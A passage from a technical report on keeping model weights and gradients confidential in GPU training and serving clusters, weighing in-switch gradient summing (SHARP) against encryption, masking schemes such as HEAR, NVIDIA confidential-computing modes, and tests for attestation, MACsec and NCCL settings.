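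Exposing a remote memory key is more dangerous, because the key is meant to authorize direct access to a server's memory. An attacker who sees one in a packet still has to send a convincing request on a valid connection. *ReDMArk*, a 2021 study of RDMA security, found that some network cards generated these keys predictably, so an attacker might be able to guess one without seeing it. Hoefler and colleagues name that study among the influences on Ultra Ethernet's security layer.

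InfiniBand packets also have checksums, but these are meant to detect accidental errors. Calculating a checksum requires no secret key, so a malicious switch can change the data and recalculate the checksum to match. MACsec, IPsec and TSS prevent this by using cryptographic tags, which nobody can recalculate without the key.

RoCE took over InfiniBand's transport protocol almost unchanged, according to Hoefler and colleagues, and it uses the same access keys. IPsec can encrypt RoCE packets because they travel inside ordinary IP packets, but it can't encrypt native InfiniBand traffic, which has no IP layer. InfiniBand can also carry IP traffic, which software can encrypt with IPsec, but the direct memory transfers that make InfiniBand fast don't travel as IP traffic.

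The InfiniBand standard therefore leaves weights, activations and gradients readable on the cables as well as in the switches. An operator who distrusts either has to use a proprietary encryption feature from the network card's supplier or encrypt the data before it reaches the card, which takes many CPU cores if done in software. A card's encryption may not cover direct memory transfers on InfiniBand, because many cards can also run as Ethernet cards and may encrypt only in that mode. The supplier should be able to say whether it does.

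## Deciding whether switches may add up gradients

End-to-end encryption prevents switches from reading gradients, and therefore from adding them up. Adding them up in the switches, called in-network reduction, shortens the all-reduce in every training step, so an operator has to weigh that speed against the risk of a compromised switch. Masking the gradients could in principle let switches add them without reading them, but it handles the floating-point numbers used in training badly, and its designers tested it on a different kind of network. For now, an operator who distrusts the switches should leave the sums to the GPUs, which may make training about 9% to 17% slower, judging by NVIDIA's figures.

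### How SHARP adds up gradients

NVIDIA builds the Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol (SHARP) into the chips of its InfiniBand switches, which form a tree. Suppose the eight single-GPU servers from the earlier example connect to two lower switches, four servers to each, and both lower switches connect to one upper switch.

Each GPU sends its 140 GB gradient to its lower switch once, as a stream of packets. The lower switch waits until it has the matching packet from all four servers, adds the numbers position by position, and sends a single packet of sums upward. The upper switch adds the two partial sums and sends the total back down, and each lower switch copies it to its four servers. The switches work on a few packets at a time, so they never need to store a whole gradient.

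Each GPU sends 140 GB this way, compared with 245 GB in a ring. On a 400-gigabit network card, that takes 2.8 seconds instead of 4.9. With more GPUs, the ring's traffic approaches 280 GB per GPU, so the saving approaches the one half that NVIDIA advertises. The tree also involves less waiting, which helps small messages most. A ring of eight GPUs needs 14 rounds, while data in this tree goes up two levels and back down. NVIDIA reports that SHARP made all-reduces up to five times as fast on the Frontera supercomputer and cut delays on Microsoft's Azure cloud by nearly a factor of ten.

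The gain for a whole training run is much smaller. In a 2021 benchmark, SHARP doubled all-reduce bandwidth but made training BERT, an early language model, only 17% faster. Those two figures are consistent if the GPUs had been spending a little under a third of each step waiting for all-reduces:

1 − 1/1.17 ≈ 14.5% of the step saved

2 × 14.5% = 29% of the step spent on all-reduces before

NVIDIA also mentions an unnamed service provider whose AI workloads gained 10% to 20%. These figures come from the vendor, and BERT is tiny by current standards. A large run that overlaps communication with computation would gain less, so operators should measure their own jobs with SHARP on and off.

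### Why ordinary encryption gets in the way

AES-GCM combines data bit by bit with random-looking bytes, and that operation doesn't mix with addition. Suppose two GPUs encrypt the one-byte values 10 and 20, and the random-looking bytes are 200 and 90. The encrypted values are 194 and 78. A switch that adds them and keeps the last eight bits gets

194 + 78 − 256 = 16

The receiver knows both random-looking bytes and can try to remove them. The correct answer is 30, but undoing them bit by bit gives 130 and subtracting them gives 238. Ordinary addition carries a 1 from one bit to the next, which scrambles the result.

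The authentication tags fail as well. Each GPU calculates a tag for its own message, but the switch can't calculate one for the sum without the key, so the receiver would reject the sum even if it could decrypt it.

Homomorphic encryption allows sums on encrypted data, but most versions enlarge the data too much. *HEAR* (Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler, 2023) reports that some make single-bit inputs up to 10,000 times as large. Paillier, an older and simpler scheme that supports addition, at least doubles the data, which cancels all of SHARP's savings.

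### Letting the switches read the gradients

SHARP normally works on plaintext. Link encryption wouldn't interfere with it, but standard InfiniBand has none.

What an attacker gains depends on where the compromised switch sits in the tree.

| Switch | What it receives | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | A separate gradient from each of four servers, then the total | Try to recover training text from one server's gradient |
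| Upper | Two sums of four gradients each | Try the same with sums, which is harder |
| Either | The total for every step | Follow the fine-tuning of a public model, or change the total |

Changes to the total are hard to notice because every GPU gets the same false numbers, so all the copies of the model still match. The third generation of SHARP also lets one switch add up gradients for several workloads at once, so one compromised switch can expose more than one team or customer.

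The operator can reduce the exposure by first adding up the gradients inside each server. With eight GPUs in a server, the lower switch then receives only sums of eight gradients, which reveal less training text.

Giving the switches keys would protect data on the cables but not inside the switches. Chrapek and colleagues point out that when a network changes its routes as it runs, nobody knows in advance which switches will add the gradients, so every switch would need the keys. Decrypting and re-encrypting at each switch would also cause delay. Attested, protected environments inside the switches would be safer, but the researchers expect them to have difficulty running at full network speed.

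A company can most easily justify letting switches add up unencrypted gradients when it trains a model from scratch on switches it controls, because gradients alone don't reveal the weights. Full sharding complicates this by sending the weights through the same switches. The company would then have to encrypt the weights end to end while leaving the gradients readable, and should test whether the cluster's software can encrypt one without the other.

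### Adding only in the GPUs

If the GPUs do all the adding, the operator can encrypt everything that crosses the network but loses the speedup from SHARP. Giving up a 17% gain makes training 14.5% slower, and giving up the service provider's 10% to 20% gain makes it 9% to 17% slower. The encryption itself may slow training further.

Turning SHARP off does little to keep gradients secret unless they are also encrypted end to end. Without that encryption, the switches still forward readable gradients in a ring all-reduce, and the operator would lose SHARP's speed.

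### Adding masked numbers

Masking hides each number by adding a secret random number to it. For example, three GPUs might hold the values 10, 20 and 30 and do all arithmetic modulo 256, which means subtracting 256 whenever a result reaches 256 or more.

| | Value | Mask | What the switch sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU 1 | 10 | 200 | 210 |
| GPU 2 | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| GPU 3 | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Sum, modulo 256 | 60 | 84 | 144 |

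With all sums taken modulo 256, the switch adds 210, 110 and 80 and returns 144. The GPUs subtract the sum of their masks, 84, to get 60. The 210 reveals nothing about the 10, because every possible value has exactly one mask that would produce 210, and all the masks are equally likely.

In this simple form, each GPU has to generate everyone's masks to work out their sum. With 1,000 GPUs, that means 1,000 masks for every number in the gradient. Chrapek and colleagues avoid this in their system, HEAR, by making most of the masks cancel. Each GPU adds its own mask and subtracts the next GPU's, except the last GPU, which only adds its own:

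10 + 200 − 90 = 120

20 + 90 − 50 = 60

30 + 50 = 80

The switch adds these and returns 260 − 256 = 4. Only the first GPU's mask is left in the sum, so every GPU subtracts that mask, 200, and gets −196, which is 60 modulo 256. Unmasking takes the same work however many GPUs take part.

### Keys, fresh masks and failures

The GPUs need shared secrets to generate matching masks. In HEAR, each process (a running copy of the program) stores six keys, however large the group is. The process uses AES to turn these keys into a different mask for each position in the gradient, so the processes never have to send the masks. This protects the gradients from the network, including the network cards, but not from an attacker who takes over one of the processes and its keys.

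Masks must also be new for every all-reduce. If the first GPU used the mask 200 twice, for a gradient of 10 and then one of 12, the switch would receive 210 and 212, and anyone reading its data could tell that the gradient had risen by 2. To prevent this, HEAR changes a shared key before each all-reduce. A job that restored old keys from a checkpoint could repeat its masks, so it should create new keys after every restart. HEAR creates new keys whenever a program sets up a communication group.

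If a failure in the middle of a sum keeps one GPU's masked values from arriving, the remaining masks don't cancel and the total is meaningless. This matters little in a tightly synchronized training run, because the job usually has to repeat the step anyway.

### Floating-point numbers

Training normally stores gradients as floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. Adding a large mask to a gradient rounds away the gradient's useful digits. In 32-bit format, for example, 1,000,000 + 0.02 rounds to 1,000,000, so subtracting the mask gives 0 instead of 0.02.

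HEAR's main method for floating-point sums multiplies by the mask instead. If two GPUs have gradients of 0.02 and 0.01 and the mask is 1,500, they send 30 and 15. The switch returns 45, and dividing by 1,500 gives 0.03. This works only if all the GPUs use the same mask for a given position, so the values they send reveal that the first gradient is about twice the second. An attacker at the switch who learned one GPU's gradient could work out the others. Chrapek and colleagues acknowledge that this version doesn't hide matching values on different processes, and they claim weaker security for it than for integer sums.

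A more secure variant turns each number *x* into e^*x*, has the switch multiply the results, and takes the logarithm at the end. It loses more precision and works only for a small range of values. Both methods also need changes to the switch's arithmetic circuits, because the exponents have to wrap around as the integers do in the masking example.

The alternative is to convert the gradients to integers. The GPUs multiply them by a shared scale and round. They have to choose the scale without the switch's help, because a switch that could compare masked values could also recover the original values. The integers also need spare bits so that the true total doesn't wrap around. With 16-bit integers and eight servers, three bits are spare, leaving 13 bits, or 8,192 levels, for each gradient. With 1,024 contributors, only six bits are left, or 64 levels, which is very coarse for gradients that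 can differ in size by many factors of ten.

Using 32-bit integers solves the precision problem but doubles the traffic.

| Method, for the eight-server example | Sent per GPU per step | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| SHARP with plaintext 16-bit gradients | 140 GB | The switches can read and change them |
| Encrypted ring, 16-bit gradients | 245 GB | Slower than SHARP |
| Masked 16-bit integers | 140 GB | Low precision |
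| Masked 32-bit integers | 280 GB | More traffic than the ring |
| Masked 32-bit integers with 64-bit tags | 840 GB | Far more traffic than the ring |

Masking therefore makes little sense for a run that sends 16-bit gradients, unless the run can tolerate the lower precision. Some runs add up gradients in 32-bit format. For those runs, an encrypted ring would send 490 GB per GPU, while masked integers would send 280 GB, which is 43% less.

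### A switch that changes the total

Masking hides the numbers but doesn't protect them from changes. If the switch returns 145 instead of 144 in the masking example, the GPUs calculate 61 and can't tell that it is wrong.

Chrapek and colleagues describe tags that the switch can add up along with the data. Each GPU has a secret number *s* for each masked value *c*, and all the GPUs share a secret *Z*. The tag is

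σ = (s − c)/Z

modulo a large prime. Small whole numbers are enough to show the idea. Let *Z* be 5, let the masked values be 10, 20 and 30, and let the secrets be 40, 35 and 80. The tags are 6, 3 and 10. The switch returns 60 as the sum of the values and 19 as the sum of the tags. The GPUs calculate 60 + 19 × 5 = 155, which matches 40 + 35 + 80. If the switch changed 60 to 61, the result would be 156, and without *Z* the switch couldn't adjust the tags to match.

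The problem is that adding a 64-bit tag to every 32-bit number triples the traffic, as the last row of the table shows. The researchers didn't measure this method, and they knew of no equivalent for floating-point numbers.

For integers, a check that takes less work should be possible, although the HEAR paper doesn't test it. Each GPU multiplies the numbers in its unmasked gradient by secret random coefficients, which are the same on every GPU, and adds up the products modulo a large prime to get a single number. The GPUs add these numbers over encrypted connections and compare the result with the same calculation on the switch's total. If a switch that doesn't know the coefficients changed anything, the results would almost certainly differ. The coefficients have to be new each time, and each GPU has to read through its gradient and the total once more.

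### What HEAR and NET-SA achieved

Chrapek and colleagues tested HEAR on Piz Daint, a Swiss supercomputer with a 100-gigabit Cray Aries network. They assumed processes run in secure environments and that everything outside them, including network cards, switches and system administrators, may be hostile. With integers and 16 MiB messages, HEAR peaked at 9.5 GB per second, against 11.1 for the standard software. It kept about 80% of normal speed as the test grew to 1,152 processes on 32 servers.

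This measured the slowdown from masking on that network, not on SHARP switches. If masking also cut SHARP's speed by 20%, masked sums on eight servers would still be about 1.4 times as fast (1.75 × 0.8) as a ring that sends numbers of the same size.

The researchers also simulated training with 32-bit floating-point gradients. Masking lengthened each training step by 3% to 17.5% for three models, including GPT-3, and by 31% for ResNet-152, an image model that communicates only through all-reduces. Repeated encryption and decryption changed 32-bit values by about one part in eight million on average, which is negligible for most training.

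HEAR masked gradients on the CPU, where one core could mask 9 GB per second or unmask 18 GB per second. At those rates, doing both at the full speed of a current 400-gigabit network card would take about eight cores. Generating the masks on the GPU would avoid this CPU load and keep readable gradients out of host memory, but would require new software.

*NET-SA* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is instead designed for separate organizations that train a model together through a central server they don't fully trust. Each client sends its masked gradient to the server and sends the seed, the short secret number that generates its masks, to a programmable switch. The switch adds up only the seeds of clients that are still online, and the server uses that sum to remove the masks from the total gradient. This solves the problem of masks that don't cancel when a client drops out.

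NET-SA requires trusting the switch, because the switch holds every client's seed in readable form. Ren and colleagues argue that an internet provider could run the switch and back it with its own reputation. If the switch and the server cooperated, they could unmask each client's gradient. NET-SA therefore doesn't suit an operator who wants to avoid trusting switches.

It is also far too slow for large models. In a test with an Intel Tofino switch and 10-gigabit links, the server took 27 seconds to combine 50,000 values from each of 500 simulated clients. Removing the masks, which requires solving a hard mathematical problem for each value, took more than half of that time. A model with 70 billion parameters has 1.4 million times as many values, so one training step would take more than a year if the time grew in proportion.

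| | HEAR, integers | HEAR, floating point | NET-SA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it keep gradients from the switch? | Yes | Partly, since ratios between GPUs show | Only if the switch and server don't cooperate |
| What the switch adds | Masked gradients | Masked gradients | Seeds |
| Measured speed | About 80% of normal | 3% to 31% longer training steps, simulated | 27 seconds for 500 clients with 50,000 values each |
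| Precision | Exact, after conversion to integers | Small losses, depending on the format | Needs values in a small, fixed range |
| Could it run on unmodified SHARP switches? | Probably | No | No |

HEAR's integer version is the only one of these that looks compatible with existing SHARP switches. It only needs the switch to add integers and wrap around on overflow. An operator would have to confirm that the switch wraps around, because stopping at the largest possible value would ruin the unmasking. NET-SA needs a switch that can store and select seeds for individual clients, so it requires programmable hardware.

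### The same conflict inside a server

NVIDIA's NVLink switches can also add up numbers, using a feature called NVLink SHARP. Programs use this feature through multicast, the packet-copying function that CC mode blocks on Blackwell. According to Verma and Drean, Blackwell's switches are outside the trusted boundary and can't work on plaintext. The GPUs therefore do the addition themselves and exchange the data over encrypted connections, in a ring or a tree. This supports the view that Blackwell's switches don't have the keys to the traffic.

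NVIDIA's operations guide rules out multicast in single-GPU CC mode and Protected PCIe but has no entry for Blackwell's multi-GPU mode. Asad and Grunseid cite NVIDIA's white paper for the restriction on Blackwell, but that paper, by Nertney and Mandakolathur, doesn't mention multicast. The best evidence for Blackwell is that both groups of testers ran into the restriction. NVIDIA also changed SGLang so that one of its combined operations could run without multicast.

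Verma and Drean suggest that Hopper keeps multicast because its switches are inside the trusted boundary, and that this helps explain why Blackwell loses more speed in CC mode. But NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes also list the multicast functions as unsupported in Protected PCIe. Verma and Drean tested in 2026, so a newer driver may have added support. If it didn't, that part of their explanation is wrong.

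In theory, the loss could be large. At the B200's 900 GB per second, and with encrypted transfers at roughly 89% of that speed, the best possible times for an all-reduce of 140 GB on eight GPUs are

with in-switch sums and no encryption: 140 / 900 ≈ 0.16 seconds

with an encrypted ring: 245 / (0.89 × 900) ≈ 0.31 seconds

The ring takes almost twice as long, and most of the difference comes from losing the in-switch sums.

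Measurements on real systems include the loss of multicast, but none of them separates it from the other costs of CC mode.

| Test | Slowdown in CC mode |
|---|---|
| Verma and Drean, full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model on eight B300s | 21.0% lower throughput |
| The same model, training only a small set of added weights | 29.7% lower throughput |
| Verma and Drean, text generation with Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s | 30% to 48% lower throughput |
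| Asad and Grunseid, training on eight B200s with 16-bit arithmetic | 11% to 13% longer steps |
| Asad and Grunseid, the same with 8-bit arithmetic | 24% longer steps |

Asad and Grunseid's all-reduce test on four GPUs doesn't settle the question either. Without in-switch sums, four GPUs have to send 50% more data, but the all-reduce took only 19% longer in CC mode, and encryption could explain most of that increase. The comparison run without CC mode may not have used in-switch sums. If it didn't, a job that depends on them would slow down more in CC mode than the test shows.

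Verma and Drean also found that each small exchange between GPUs took 10 to 15 microseconds longer in CC mode on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper. Because Hopper has a similar delay without encrypting NVLink, they attribute it to a fixed setup overhead in NVIDIA's firmware. If Hopper, like Blackwell, loses multicast in CC mode, that loss could cause part of the delay on both.

Software can make the slowdown far worse than it has to be. The news site gentic.news relayed a user's bug report that CC mode slowed SGLang by 61% with Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, and blamed missing multicast. That is weak evidence on its own, and Asad and Grunseid measured a far smaller slowdown with the same model, also without multicast. They used a modified SGLang and split the model in a way that needed fewer all-reduces. A program may use multicast for one small part of a combined operation and abandon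 the whole operation when multicast is missing. Verma and Drean recommend rewriting these operations so that the rest still runs.

The benefit of in-switch sums also depends on how the operator splits the model. Tensor parallelism benefits most because it needs all-reduces in every layer. Mixture-of-experts traffic benefits little because each GPU sends different data to each of the others. In Verma and Drean's tests with one request at a time, Kimi K2.6 kept 59% of its normal throughput when split across four GPUs and 46% across eight. With 128 requests, it kept 73% and 68%. Two four-GPU copies may therefore serve users better than one eight-GPU copy if the model fits on four GPUs.

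### In-switch sums in a rack

In a rack with 72 GPUs, a ring would send 1.97 times as much data per GPU as summing in the switches would. NVIDIA's release notes for the GB300 NVL72, a Blackwell rack of that size, list NVLink SHARP as a supported feature. It may not work in CC mode, since the eight-GPU Blackwell servers also support it but lose it when CC mode is on.

Similarly, NVIDIA's claim that confidential computing (CC) covers the whole Vera Rubin rack doesn't establish that its switches can add up gradients while CC mode is on. A buyer can test this by running an all-reduce in CC mode and checking NCCL's log to see whether the operation used NVLink SHARP.

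If the switches add up gradients, they can almost certainly read the data, unless NVIDIA has adopted some form of masking, so it matters who controls them. If they don't, the buyer should plan for nearly twice the all-reduce traffic and base performance estimates on tests with CC mode on.

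## Choosing a configuration and testing it

Several features, such as summing gradients in the switches, work only if some device can read the data. An operator who picks features for speed first may find later that they are incompatible with the protection the data needs. The safer order is to decide who must not read the data, then where encryption must end to keep them out, then which features that choice rules out, and finally how much slowdown is acceptable.

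| Who must not read the data | Where encryption must end | What the operator may lose | Slowdown to plan for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tapping a cable | In the next device | Some Ethernet flow control | Under 1% of bandwidth with large frames |
| A switch administrator | In the network cards | Sums in network switches, some load balancing | 9% to 17% if the job relied on SHARP |
| A host administrator | In the confidential VM and the GPU | GPUDirect RDMA, GPU sharing, most profiling | 1% to 8% for well-adapted serving, 10% to 32% for training |
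| A technician with bus probes | Inside the CPU and GPU packages | Hopper's Protected PCIe mode | The same as for a host administrator |

No endpoint keeps out a laboratory that can open a GPU package, so that attacker calls for physical control of the chips.

To avoid dropping packets, many RoCE networks depend on priority flow control (first row), which pauses traffic before a switch's buffer overflows. Cisco (2023) listed it as unsupported with MACsec on its Nexus 9000 switches, so a buyer should check whether the current model supports the two together.

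The upper end of the training range comes from Verma and Drean, who fine-tuned a 31-billion-parameter model on eight H200s. CC mode reduced throughput by 18% when they updated every weight and by 32% when they trained only a small set of added weights. Each training test ran inside a single server. Confidential training across servers would also lose GPUDirect RDMA, and none of these studies measured the effect.

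For a busy text service, Verma and Drean suggest planning for a loss of about 14% on Hopper and 25% to 30% on Blackwell. Those figures apply to software not adapted to CC mode. If the loss is too high, the operator should try adapted software or split the model across fewer GPUs before trusting another group of people with the data.

The next three tables apply the inventory to specific clusters. "Yes" means the attacker can read model data at that point without defeating another protection. The tables have no column for other customers because the first cluster has no other customers, the second assigns every GPU to one VM, and the third encrypts NVLink traffic. In all three clusters, a supply-chain attacker can read whatever the altered device handles.

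### A training cluster the company owns

The company has MACsec on every Ethernet link and SHARP turned on. This requires two networks, because NVIDIA's SHARP runs on InfiniBand switches and MACsec encrypts only Ethernet. In practice, MACsec protects the Ethernet network used for storage and management, while gradients and weights cross InfiniBand unencrypted. A reviewer who checks MACsec on every Ethernet port could miss the network that carries most of the model data.

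| Exposure point | Cable tap | Switch administrator | Host administrator | Technician with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory | No | No | Yes | Yes, unless the CPU encrypts memory |
| PCIe connections and network cards | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPU memory | No | No | Yes | No |
| NVLink | No | No | Yes, by reading the GPUs | Yes, with specialized equipment |
| Ethernet cables and switches | No | Yes | No | Only inside a switch |
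| InfiniBand cables and switches | Yes | Yes | Only the server's own traffic | Yes |

The easiest change that removes the most exposure is to the training software's sharding setting. With full sharding across servers, the weights cross the InfiniBand switches twice per step. If the company shards the model only among the GPUs inside each server, every server has a complete copy, the GPUs exchange weights over NVLink, and only gradients cross the network.

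For the 70-billion-parameter example, the training state takes 1,120 GB, which fits in the roughly 1,460 GB of memory on a server's eight B200s. After the GPUs in a server add up their gradients, each one holds an eighth of the result, 17.5 GB, and sends it to the switches. Someone who controls a switch gets sums of gradients, which don't reveal the weights of a model trained from scratch. The starting weights must still be encrypted when they are sent to each server.

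This layout doesn't help if the model is too large for one server. It may also interfere with SHARP, because NVIDIA supports SHARP's streaming mode on only one communication group, and the layout creates a separate group for each of the eight GPU positions. The company should check that SHARP still runs.

Host administrators can still read everything in the servers. CC mode would prevent that, but it is poorly suited to a large run because it disables GPUDirect RDMA, so the practical measure for now is to give fewer people access.

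### A rented Hopper server

Suppose a company rents eight H100s in Protected PCIe mode to serve its model. The weights are encrypted on disk, and only the confidential VM can decrypt them. Users' encrypted connections end at the provider's gateway, which forwards the prompts to the server unencrypted.

| Exposure point | Cable tap | Switch administrator | Host administrator | Technician with probes |
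|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network behind the gateway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buffers for the network card | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The VM's private memory | No | No | No, by design | Possibly, with an interposer |
| PCIe connection to the GPUs | No | No | No | No |
| GPU memory | No | No | No | No |
| NVLink and its switches | No | No | No | Yes, with specialized equipment |

The best change here is to terminate users' connections inside the VM, which protects the data in the first two rows from all four attackers. This adds almost no overhead because prompts and answers are tiny. The gateway can still distribute requests among servers, but any logging or filtering that reads the text has to move into the VM. Protecting the data in the NVLink row would require renting Blackwell GPUs instead.

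NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list further practical limits. NCCL is the only GPU communication library that works in this mode, and programs fail if their processes share GPU memory through CUDA's interprocess functions. NCCL 2.26.2 can run up to 10% slower in this mode, but version 2.26.3 fixes the slowdown.

The VM also can't replace its encryption keys while it runs, so the customer has to shut it down and start it again to get new ones. NVIDIA warns that if the encryption counter runs out, transfers fail and the application crashes. That could happen only if the usable part of the counter is much smaller than the full 96 bits. Planned restarts would deal with both problems.

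### A rented Blackwell system

The third cluster has several B200 servers with NVLink encryption. The provider's network cards encrypt all traffic between servers end to end, and no switch adds up gradients.

| Exposure point | Cable tap | Switch administrator | Host administrator | Technician with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared buffers for the network card | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Network card | No | No | Yes, through its firmware | Yes, on its PCIe connection |
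| Network cables and switches | No | No | No | No |
| The VM's private memory | No | No | No, by design | Possibly, with an interposer |
| PCIe connection to the GPUs | No | No | No | No |
| GPU memory | No | No | No | No |
| NVLink and its switches | No | No | Probably not | No |

The provider can truthfully call this end-to-end encryption, but the encryption starts and ends at the network cards, outside the VMs. CC mode rules out GPUDirect RDMA, so the data sits unencrypted in a buffer that the host can read before the card encrypts it. Moving the endpoints into the VMs removes the exposures listed in the first two rows.

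This takes CPU time, though less than the cards' full speed would require, because CC mode already limits how fast data leaves the GPUs. If eight GPUs each send 12 GB per second and one core encrypts 13.9 GB per second, the VM needs

8 × 12 / 13.9 ≈ 7 cores

to encrypt outgoing data and about the same to decrypt what arrives.

"Probably not" in the NVLink row reflects the host's control of the NVLink switches and the open question of who has the keys.

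### Testing attestation and debug modes

Before releasing the key that decrypts the weights, a key server should check evidence from the CPU, every GPU and, in Protected PCIe mode, the four NVLink switches. NVIDIA's attestation service can verify the CPU and GPU evidence together.

A successful startup shows only that the key server accepts a good machine. To find out whether it rejects bad ones, the operator can request the key to a dummy model from:

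- a VM with an altered boot image
- a machine with outdated firmware
- a server with CC mode off on one GPU
- a machine that presents another machine's GPU report.

The third case can arise by accident. Lenovo Press's commands for turning on CC mode configure and reset the GPUs one at a time, so a script that stops halfway could leave CC mode on for only some of a server's GPUs.

A GPU's "ready" flag cannot replace this check. In full CC mode, the driver accepts no work until the flag is on, but a user can turn it on by hand without attestation. In developer mode, the flag is on from the start. NVIDIA states that attestation fails for a GPU in developer mode, so the operator should start a GPU in that mode and confirm that the key server refuses it. The key server should also refuse a confidential VM in debug mode, because the host can then inspect the VM's memory.

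Debug modes are easy to leave on because engineers have good reasons to use them. Asad and Grunseid, for example, had to turn on the GPU's debug mode to time individual commands. An engineer investigating a slow job may do the same and forget to turn it off.

NVIDIA's operations guide also tells operators to keep persistence mode on. Without it, the driver discards the session keys when the GPU goes idle, and the GPU can't start a new session until a reset wipes its memory. The key server should require new evidence after every such reset.

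Even a strict key server verifies the machine's state only at the moment of the check. It can't detect an unknown flaw in approved firmware, and an attacker who has extracted a signing key from a CPU can forge the evidence the server checks.

### Testing whether MACsec refuses unencrypted traffic

A switch with MACsec enabled can still send unencrypted traffic. Juniper Networks' *Configuring Advanced MACsec Features* describes two modes for handling a link whose key exchange has failed. In the default mode, `must-secure`, the switch drops all ordinary traffic. In `should-secure` mode, it sends the traffic unencrypted, which suits network providers that care more about availability than secrecy.

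Two other settings need checking. Integrity-only mode detects changes to the data but doesn't encrypt it. An offset of 30 or 50 bytes leaves the start of each packet readable so that other equipment can balance the load.

To test a link, the operator can schedule downtime, give the two ends different keys, and try to send data. No data should arrive. On Juniper Networks' equipment, this test can make an encrypted link appear unencrypted if done carelessly. If the operator changes the key's name as well as its value, the switches keep using the old key and encrypted traffic continues. A backup key can have the same effect. The operator should change only the value, remove the backup key, and set `disable-preceding-key` for the test.

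On some switches, disabling the key exchange protocol turns MACsec off altogether and removes the access control, so unencrypted traffic resumes, according to Extreme Networks' *Enabling the MACsec Key Agreement Protocol (MKA)*. A link that passed the test can therefore carry readable data after one administrative command. The operator should set an alert for that change, because the test covers only one link on one day. The test also doesn't show what a switch does with the data after decrypting it.

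### Reading the communication library's logs

NCCL can record how it carries out each all-reduce. Setting `NCCL_DEBUG=INFO` turns on the log, and `NCCL_DEBUG_SUBSYS` selects which topics it covers. NVIDIA lists `TUNING` for the choice of algorithm, `NVLS` for sums in NVLink switches and `NET` for the network connection. Google Cloud's *Collect and understand NCCL/gIB logs* advises writing the log to a file, because too many console messages can stop a job.

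NCCL has separate settings for summing data in NVLink switches and in InfiniBand switches. It uses NVLink SHARP by default on systems that support it, according to NVIDIA, and `NCCL_NVLS_ENABLE=0` turns it off. For InfiniBand, `NCCL_COLLNET_ENABLE=1` turns SHARP on when a job uses NVIDIA's network plugin (NVIDIA). An operator who wants no switch to sum gradients should check both settings and confirm the result in the log.

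The log doesn't show whether the data was encrypted. It also leaves out any all-reduce that doesn't go through NCCL, such as the custom one in the serving software that Asad and Grunseid tested. After the check, the operator should remove the debugging settings, because NVIDIA's *Environment Variables* warns that leaving them in place can cause crashes, hangs or poor performance.

### Searching for a marker

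The known-pattern search for host memory also works for data in transit and is the most direct test of encryption. The operator can generate a random 64-byte marker, fill a large buffer with copies of it, and send the buffer from one GPU to another. A packet with 4 KB of data then contains about 64 copies, so the test doesn't depend on where the packets begin and end.

An all-reduce would normally scramble the marker by adding other numbers to it. If one GPU holds the marker and all the others hold zeros, the marker appears intact in the partial sums and in the total. This works only if the marker's bytes represent ordinary numbers and the job sums the values without averaging or compressing them.

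While the transfer runs, the operator searches for the marker in authorized captures from the cables and the host's memory, including the buffers that a confidential VM shares with the host. The operator should capture cable traffic with a physical tap rather than a switch's mirror port, because the marker could appear at the mirror port even if the cable were properly encrypted.

The operator should first run the test with encryption off and confirm that the search finds the marker. Otherwise, a mistake in the search would look the same as working encryption.

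Finding the marker proves that data is readable at that point, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that the data is protected, because the data may have passed through a buffer that nobody searched, or the software may have stored it in another format. A customer who rents a server usually can't search the host's memory, but can ask the provider to do it or repeat the test on a similar machine of their own.

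### Failures that raise no alarm

A job can keep running after one of its protections or fast connections fails. For example, NCCL can fall back from NVLink to a slow network connection. This can happen when a single-GPU setup is reused for multiple GPUs. Yin and Wang started their single-GPU B300 tests with `NVreg_NvLinkDisable=1`, and a multi-GPU VM built from the same template would have no NVLink. A startup test could measure the speed between every pair of GPUs and stop the job if any pair is below 100 GB per second, which is well below the normal 510 GB per second and well above the fallback speed.

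Within one VM, this fallback mostly wastes time, because the data probably stays in private memory. Between servers, however, if NCCL uses a network interface other than the encrypted tunnel, the gradients leave the VM unencrypted and training continues as usual. The operator can restrict NCCL's ordinary network connections to the tunnel with `NCCL_SOCKET_IFNAME` and have the VM's firewall block all other traffic between the servers.

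State from an earlier job can also persist. On the B300, setting up a group of GPUs for a customer takes 10 to 20 seconds, and Yin and Wang found that outdated records in the host's Fabric Manager caused memory-mapping errors inside the VM. They recommend checking the fabric's health before starting a VM. The customer can check the GPUs and their connections from inside the VM, but can't check the host's records.

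Earlier programs can also leave a GPU in a bad state. Asad and Grunseid sometimes found one showing 100% use while it did less work and drew more power. One of their early tests measured a 16% performance loss from CC mode for a job that actually lost 2%. They restarted the system before every later measurement. They also stopped using CUDA's event timers, which can report negative times in CC mode.

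Partial encryption is harder to notice because nothing slows down. Nokia's *Tags in clear text behavior by traffic encapsulation type* shows that a MACsec policy can be limited to frames without a VLAN tag, a label that separates several networks on one cable. Tagged traffic on the same port then doesn't match the policy. Cisco's 2023 presentation lists switch models with ports that don't support MACsec at 1 gigabit per second, a speed that management links often use.

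Monitoring networks need a separate check because they carry copies of other traffic. In September 2026, Arista described a MACsec feature for these networks that encrypts traffic between core switches, but not on the links that bring copies in or those that deliver them to analysis tools. The feature can also encrypt the connections between data centers while leaving traffic inside each one readable.

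To find gaps like these, the operator can compare each port's count of encrypted bytes with its total and investigate any large difference. Small differences are normal because the messages that set up the keys are unencrypted. Some switches don't provide all the necessary counters. On those, the operator can send the marker once for every VLAN and look for it with a tap, repeating the test whenever someone changes the switch's software or settings.
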